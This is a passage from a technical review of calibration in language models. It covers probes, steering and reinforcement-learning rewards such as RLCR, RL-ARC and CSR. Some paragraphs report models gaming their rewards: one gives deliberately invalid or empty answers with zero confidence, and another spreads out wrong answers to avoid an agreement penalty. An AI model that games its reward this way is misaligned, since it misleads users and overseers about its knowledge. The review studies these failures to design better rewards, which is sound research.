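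Perpendicular directions are limited evidence that a model encodes accuracy and confidence separately. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and values measured along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together if the hidden-state dimensions are correlated. The probes also used hidden states from different prompts, one asking for a solution and the other for a rating. Miao and Ungar addressed some of these concerns by finding ten directions for each quantity in a shared set of hidden states. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

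The result was less clear-cut when Miao and Ungar instead defined each direction as the difference between average hidden states for high and low values. The cosine similarity reached +0.26 under the rating prompt but fell as low as −0.63 under a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution together. They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning, but written reasoning can't have caused it, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded the hidden states before the model had written anything.

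They then tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They asked for confidence ratings under 11 prompts that ranged from very cautious to confident. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings. They then steered the model by adding multiples of the resulting vector to its hidden states during generation. For Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, the average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with the strongest negative setting in the results table and 99% with the strongest positive one. The effect was weaker for Qwen on some question sets.

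Steering the hidden state along this direction changes the stated number, but that doesn't show that the model normally arrives at its number this way. The vector came from prompts that told the model how confident to be, so it may partly represent compliance with such instructions. Miao and Ungar also didn't steer along the accuracy direction, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that information at all.

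A final experiment used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the model towards it. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This confirms that the hidden states contain usable information about accuracy. But the probe supplied that information after being trained on graded answers, and steering only made the model state it. A program could report the probe's estimate directly. The method also averages 50 stated ratings per question, so a single rating may be less reliable.

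Other evidence suggests that models base their stated confidence at least partly on an internal signal. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), cited by Miao and Ungar, found that models store a confidence signal near the answer and retrieve it when asked for their confidence, and that this signal contains more information than the token probabilities do.

### What agreement would show

Two calibrated confidence measures can disagree on individual answers, since one may give every answer the same number while the other gives higher numbers to answers that are more likely to be correct. But their averages over the same answers must match, because a calibrated confidence equals accuracy on average. The token scores that averaged 0.149 and 0.732 on the same answers therefore can't both have been calibrated.

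Agreement is weak evidence of correctness because all three kinds of confidence come from the same model and can reflect the same errors, such as popular misconceptions. Gani and colleagues tested two reasoning models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Their results show that these signals can change little even when accuracy drops sharply.

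| | DeepSeek-R1 8B, AIME | DeepSeek-R1 8B, HLE | QwQ-32B, AIME | QwQ-32B, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Decisiveness of wording | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Token measure | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The signals are averages over reasoning steps, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps. The token measure is also a rescaled log probability, not a probability of being right. The figures therefore don't measure calibration, but they show that all three signals can be fairly high even when the answers are nearly always wrong.

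Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, accept this limit. They use "honest mistakes" for wrong answers that a model is confident in and states confidently, which only better knowledge can fix. They defend faithfulness as a goal because a model could achieve it using only information about itself, whereas avoiding errors requires telling right answers from wrong ones. In their simulation of a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the right answers. A model that hedged its doubtful answers instead could still provide those right ones.

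Disagreement between token-level and semantic confidence might expose some consistent errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a model may give low token probabilities to a wrong answer that it repeats in every sample. But token probabilities can also be low because the answer can be worded in several ways, so anyone using this disagreement as a signal would first have to test it on questions with known answers.

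## What reinforcement learning does to each kind of calibration

When a model is rewarded for correct answers, it earns the most, on average, by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Training on such a reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty, even where its knowledge justifies only 55% confidence. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model states its confidence accurately. In response, researchers have added terms to the reward that score confidence. These terms usually improve the kind of confidence they score, but few studies check what happens to the other kinds.

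### Why a 0-or-1 reward favours certainty

Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, each with three candidate answers. Candidate A is right on 55% of the questions, B on 35% and C on 10%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

expected reward = 0.55 × P(A) + 0.35 × P(B) + 0.10 × P(C).

The expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities and always rises when probability moves from B or C to A, so the best policy is to answer A every time. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probabilities for A, B and C match their frequencies.

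| | Probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 | Always A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.435 | 0.55 |
| Expected log loss | 0.93 | Infinite |
| Semantic confidence | 0.55 | 1 |
| How often the most likely answer is right | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The always-A model is right more often on a single sample, but it has learned nothing about the questions. Taking the most common answer from many samples of the original model would have been equally accurate. The change also removes the information that disagreement between samples used to provide, because the samples now agree on every question.

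Suppose the matching model multiplies the probability of A by e^t and rescales, as in the earlier argument about easy corrections. At t = 0, the slope of its log loss is zero, so pretraining would not change the model. The slope of its expected reward is 0.55 × (0.55 − 0.435), or about 0.06, so reward training starts increasing its confidence in A immediately.

Real training usually stops short of complete certainty. Some developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model M₀, often a multiple β of the divergence KL(M ‖ M₀). The best probability for each answer is then proportional to

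starting probability × e^(chance of being right / β).

With β = 0.1, the matching model's probabilities would move to 0.92, 0.08 and 0.002. The model would no longer put all its probability on A, but its confidence in A would still be 0.37 too high.

Sharpening a model's answer distribution can improve calibration when the model is underconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on arithmetic problems, so concentrating their samples on the most common answer would bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

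A reward for correctness does not depend on how closely the model's next-token probabilities match human text, so nothing in it maintains token-level calibration. The reward is also the same whether the model states 50% or 100% confidence after a given answer, so any effect on stated confidence is a side effect of training for correctness.

### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes an early measurement of calibration on lettered multiple-choice questions. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated and became clearly worse calibrated after post-training. Post-training involved more than a 0-or-1 reward, so the charts don't isolate the effect of that reward.

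Kadavath and colleagues found similar miscalibration in Anthropic models trained with RLHF, but largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5 for every test. This suggests that training had concentrated the probabilities without scrambling their order. In the example with a penalty, a temperature of about 4 would likewise turn 0.92, 0.08 and 0.002 into 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, close to the original frequencies. No temperature can recover those frequencies from a model that gives A a probability of exactly 1.

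In the later comparison of Mistral models, the DPO version was much less calibrated than the supervised one, which also suggests that the training objective harms calibration. None of these results concerns stated confidence, the main target of later work.

### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what it might have got wrong and then writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

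z − (q − z)².

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)².

The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the example, answering A with a confidence of 0.55 gives an average reward of 0.30, compared with 0.12 for answering B with a calibrated confidence of 0.35 and 0.10 for answering A with a confidence of 1.

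The best policy still gives answer A every time. Its stated confidence of 0.55 would be calibrated, but all its samples would agree, so its semantic confidence would be 1. RLCR removes the incentive to overstate confidence in words, but not the incentive to give the same answer in every sample.

The Brier score's upper limit matters here. With log loss in its place, the expected reward for an honest answer would be

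p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19. A model could instead give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and receive a reward of 0. That gives a higher expected reward than an honest attempt unless the chance of being right is above about 0.65. A larger bonus for correct answers would shrink this range but never eliminate it, because log loss has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the bonus is large enough.

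The failure also occurred in a small experiment. A model was shown up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. On realistic questions, the log-loss model did not collapse in this way, though it was slightly less accurate and less calibrated than the Brier model.

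Removing the bonus for correct answers was more harmful. When Damani and colleagues trained an already accurate model on the Brier penalty alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated if every answer is wrong.

### How well RLCR works

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model ought to have been unsure about many of them. They then tested the model on HotpotQA with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

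| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR improved measured calibration on HotpotQA only because the model became more accurate. Nearly all the model's stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1, so, as expected, its ECE of 0.37 equaled the share of questions it got wrong. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again equaled the error rate.

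The model trained with RLCR used much more of the confidence scale, and its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than one percentage point. The improvement in calibration only partly carried over to other tasks, where the average calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the RLVR model was never trained to state a confidence. The researchers obtained its number by adding an unfinished sentence about confidence to the end of its response for the model to complete. In a fairer test, they trained the RLVR model with the Brier penalty applied only to the analysis and the number, leaving its reasoning and answers unchanged. This reduced ECE to 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on the other datasets. Most of the gain in calibration therefore came from training the stated number rather than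 from training it together with the answers, although AUROC on the other datasets reached only 0.57.

Writing out an analysis helped too, but much less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The size of the effect depends on the starting model. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, ECE was 0.34 before training, 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR. For an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model, the corresponding values were 0.79, 0.38 and 0.09. In a separate experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, ECE on mathematics was 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR.

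Damani and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in the RLVR model. This average had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, nearly as bad as that of the stated confidence, though its AUROC was 0.72. The probabilities were high because the model had usually reached an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens that repeated the answer were easy to predict. We can't tell how either reward affected token confidence without the same measurement on the base and RLCR models.

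### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to improve the transfer to new tasks by having the model state a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. If a is the confidence in the answer and r the confidence in the reasoning, they subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- 0.4 × (a − r)² if the answer is right
- 0.15 × r² if the answer is wrong

This sacrifices the property that made RLCR attractive, because stating the true chance of being right no longer earns the highest expected reward. The penalty for wrong answers lowers r, and the penalty for right answers then lowers a towards r. For an answer with an even chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when a is about 0.47. This small downward bias is useful for models that tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

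Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six sets of reasoning and factual questions. ECE was 0.50 after RLVR, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC. Accuracy was 47.6% after RLVR, 46.0% after RLCR and 47.3% after RL-ARC, so RL-ARC avoided most of RLCR's loss of accuracy.

RL-ARC was no better than RLCR at ranking these answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for both. Lee and Lee then shuffled the RL-ARC model's confidences at random among its answers. ECE rose only to 0.19, still slightly lower than with RLCR's unshuffled confidences. Much of the improvement on these questions therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall. With Qwen3-8B, both methods ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.69 for RL-ARC and 0.66 for RLCR.

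### Rewarding agreement between samples

Training a model's stated confidence does not ensure that it matches the model's other behaviour. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward*, sampled eight responses per question from a model trained with RLCR and found that it often stated different confidences for the same answer. This makes any single number less dependable, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since one line of reasoning may give better grounds for an answer than another.

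Calibration with semantic reward (CSR) trains a model without asking it to state its confidence as a number. The model samples eight answers to each question, and a language model judges which are right and which mean the same thing. The reward is higher when a right answer agrees with the other samples or a wrong answer disagrees with them. CSR adds this to the ordinary reward for correctness, with a weight that grows during training.

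Yu and colleagues describe the goal as a confidence close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. This goal is to separate right answers from wrong ones, rather than to calibrate confidence. A model that reached it would also be calibrated, but only because its confidence would show exactly which answers were right. If a model can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones in a group where 70% are right, calibration requires a confidence of 0.70 for that group, not one close to 0 or 1.

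The formula could favour either goal, depending on how one computes it. Let s be the share of other samples that agree with an answer, and a its chance of being right. In their mathematical analysis, Yu and colleagues use the average

a log s + (1 − a) log(1 − s),

which is highest at s = a. This is log loss with its sign reversed, so it rewards calibration. Their definition of the reward, however, compares the samples in pairs, and each pair either agrees or disagrees. A mismatch then involves the logarithm of zero, so a program has to cap the penalty at some value C. The average penalty becomes

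C × [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s],

which is linear in s. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, it is lowest when all the samples agree, just as the linear score rewards a forecaster for overstating a 70% chance of rain.

Even the calibrated version leaves some overconfidence when it is combined with the reward for correctness. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, right 70% and 30% of the time, and the two rewards have equal weight. The combined reward is then highest when the likelier answer's share is about 0.77. This is still much closer to 0.7 than the share of 1 that would maximize the correctness reward alone.

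The agreement term can't replace the reward for correctness either. A model can avoid nearly all the penalty by giving a different wrong answer in each sample. When Yu and colleagues trained on the agreement term alone, AUROC was very high but accuracy collapsed.

### A case where RLVR improved calibration

Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. They converted semantic entropy into a confidence score, e^(−entropy), and compared it with the fraction of the eight sampled answers that were correct. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

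| Model | ECE before training | ECE after RLVR | ECE after CSR | AUROC before training | AUROC after RLVR | AUROC after CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.062 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.047 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

CSR improved both measures for all three models. But on the three datasets other than HotpotQA, accuracy was lower than the starting model's in eight of nine cases, usually by one or two percentage points.

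More surprisingly, RLVR reduced ECE for Llama and Mistral and left it almost unchanged for Qwen. The paper's table doesn't show that a 0-or-1 reward harms calibration, although the paper repeats the usual view that it does.

Higher accuracy explains part of the result. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 18% to 30%, which would reduce an overconfident model's calibration error even if its samples became no more varied. But Llama's ECE also fell on two sets where its accuracy dropped slightly. It may have been underconfident on those sets to begin with, in which case more agreement among its samples would help, but ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

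The training was also fairly gentle, since it changed only a small set of added weights, made a single pass through the questions and included a KL penalty of 0.1. The models were already instruction-tuned, so they may have lost much of their calibration before the experiment. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of base models with instruction-tuned ones would include that earlier loss.

The result also depends on the method for deciding whether two answers match. When Yu and colleagues matched answers by word overlap instead of a language model's judgement, RLVR raised Llama's average ECE from 0.142 to 0.159 but still lowered Mistral's from 0.188 to 0.174.

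The confidence measure e^(−entropy) is also not quite the right number to compare with accuracy. If a model gave A, B and C exactly the probabilities with which they are right, this confidence would be 0.40, while 43.5% of its samples would be right. Such a model would therefore show a small error despite being perfectly matched. This error is too small to explain the larger figures in the table, but it matters for differences of one or two hundredths.

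Yu and colleagues report that CSR is much better calibrated than RLCR, whose average ECE was 0.175 for Llama. But this comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the choice of measure, because they took RLCR's confidence from the number stated in one response and CSR's from agreement among eight responses. They also counted any response without a readable confidence as a wrong answer given with full confidence. A cleaner test would measure both kinds of confidence in both models.

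### Writing out several answers

A model can also describe its uncertainty by listing alternative answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to write several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty over the listed confidences.

For the questions with candidates A, B and C, a model that may list three answers does best by listing all of them, with confidences of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. This list can match the true frequencies even if the model writes the same list every time. "Distribution" here means a set of stated probabilities, so the method trains verbalized calibration, not the distribution from which the model samples.

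The experiments used Qwen3-8B on three tasks: medical diagnosis, where several conditions could count as right; the harder version of HotpotQA, where at least one of the two relevant paragraphs was missing; and programming, where different programs could solve the same problem. The table shows the ECE of the stated confidence in the top answer.

| Training | Diagnosis | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | Programming |
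|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier penalty | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The Brier penalty helped in every comparison, but on HotpotQA the model that listed three answers was much worse calibrated than the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the three-answer model tended to make its confidences add up to 1. This would be correct if one of the three answers were always right, but with paragraphs missing, fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, but training did not remove the tendency. Under a proper score, the best report has the highest expected reward, but training can reinforce that report only if the model produces it during training.

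Listing answers preserved more variety. On the diagnosis task, 30 responses from the model trained to give one answer contained about four different diagnoses on average. Ten lists of three from the model trained to list answers contained about eight, and more of them were right. However, the top answer in the lists was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for single-answer training with the Brier penalty.

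### Scoring the decision to answer

A model can act on its uncertainty without stating a number by saying "I don't know". Under 0-or-1 grading, that answer always earns zero, while a guess has some chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. A developer who selects models by these scores reinforces the same guessing that the training reward encourages.

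They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Answering A in the running example would earn 0.10 on average at a target of 0.5 but lose 0.80 at a target of 0.75, so the model should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

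Kalai and colleagues call the resulting skill behavioural calibration. A model has this skill if, for any target, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the target and declines otherwise. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's rates of right and wrong answers at different targets, without reading token probabilities or asking for a percentage.

A single target reveals little about confidence. At a target of 0.75, answers with chances of 0.76 and 0.99 call for the same decision. Scores at many targets contain much more information, and together they are equivalent to RLCR. Suppose a model gives an answer at every target below q and declines at every target above it. If one weights the score at each target by 2(1 − t), the total over all targets is

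∫₀^q 2(z − t) dt = 2zq − q² = z − (q − z)².

The last step works because z is either 0 or 1. The result is exactly the RLCR reward, with q inferred from the model's decisions instead of its words. In principle, training with randomly chosen targets could encourage the same calibration without teaching the model to write percentages.

Kalai and colleagues propose this as a way to grade models and did not train one on it. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that has one fixed threshold, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling these values and subtracting 1 gives the scores for a target of 0.5. The trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the other sets, better than after RLVR but much worse than after RLCR. To get a number for every question, though, they had to instruct the model never to decline,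 so their figures show how the training affected stated confidence but not how well the model decided when to answer.

### What each study measured

Most of these studies measured the kind of confidence that their reward was meant to improve.

| Training reward | What the reward scores | Confidence measured after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | Whether the answer is right | Stated confidence, answer-token probability and agreement between samples, in different studies |
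| RLCR | Stated confidence in one answer, and correctness | Stated confidence |
| RL-ARC | Stated confidence in the answer and the reasoning, and correctness | Stated confidence |
| CSR | Agreement between samples, and correctness | Agreement between samples |
| Several answers with a Brier penalty | Stated confidence in each answer, and the number of right answers | Stated confidence |
| Credit for declining | The decision to answer | Stated confidence |

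The table has no results for calibration over the next token of human-written text. The GPT-4 charts come closest, but they cover only the letters of multiple-choice answers. These studies also did not compare agreement between samples before and after RLCR, although its reward favours a model that gives the same answer every time and writes "55%" after it.
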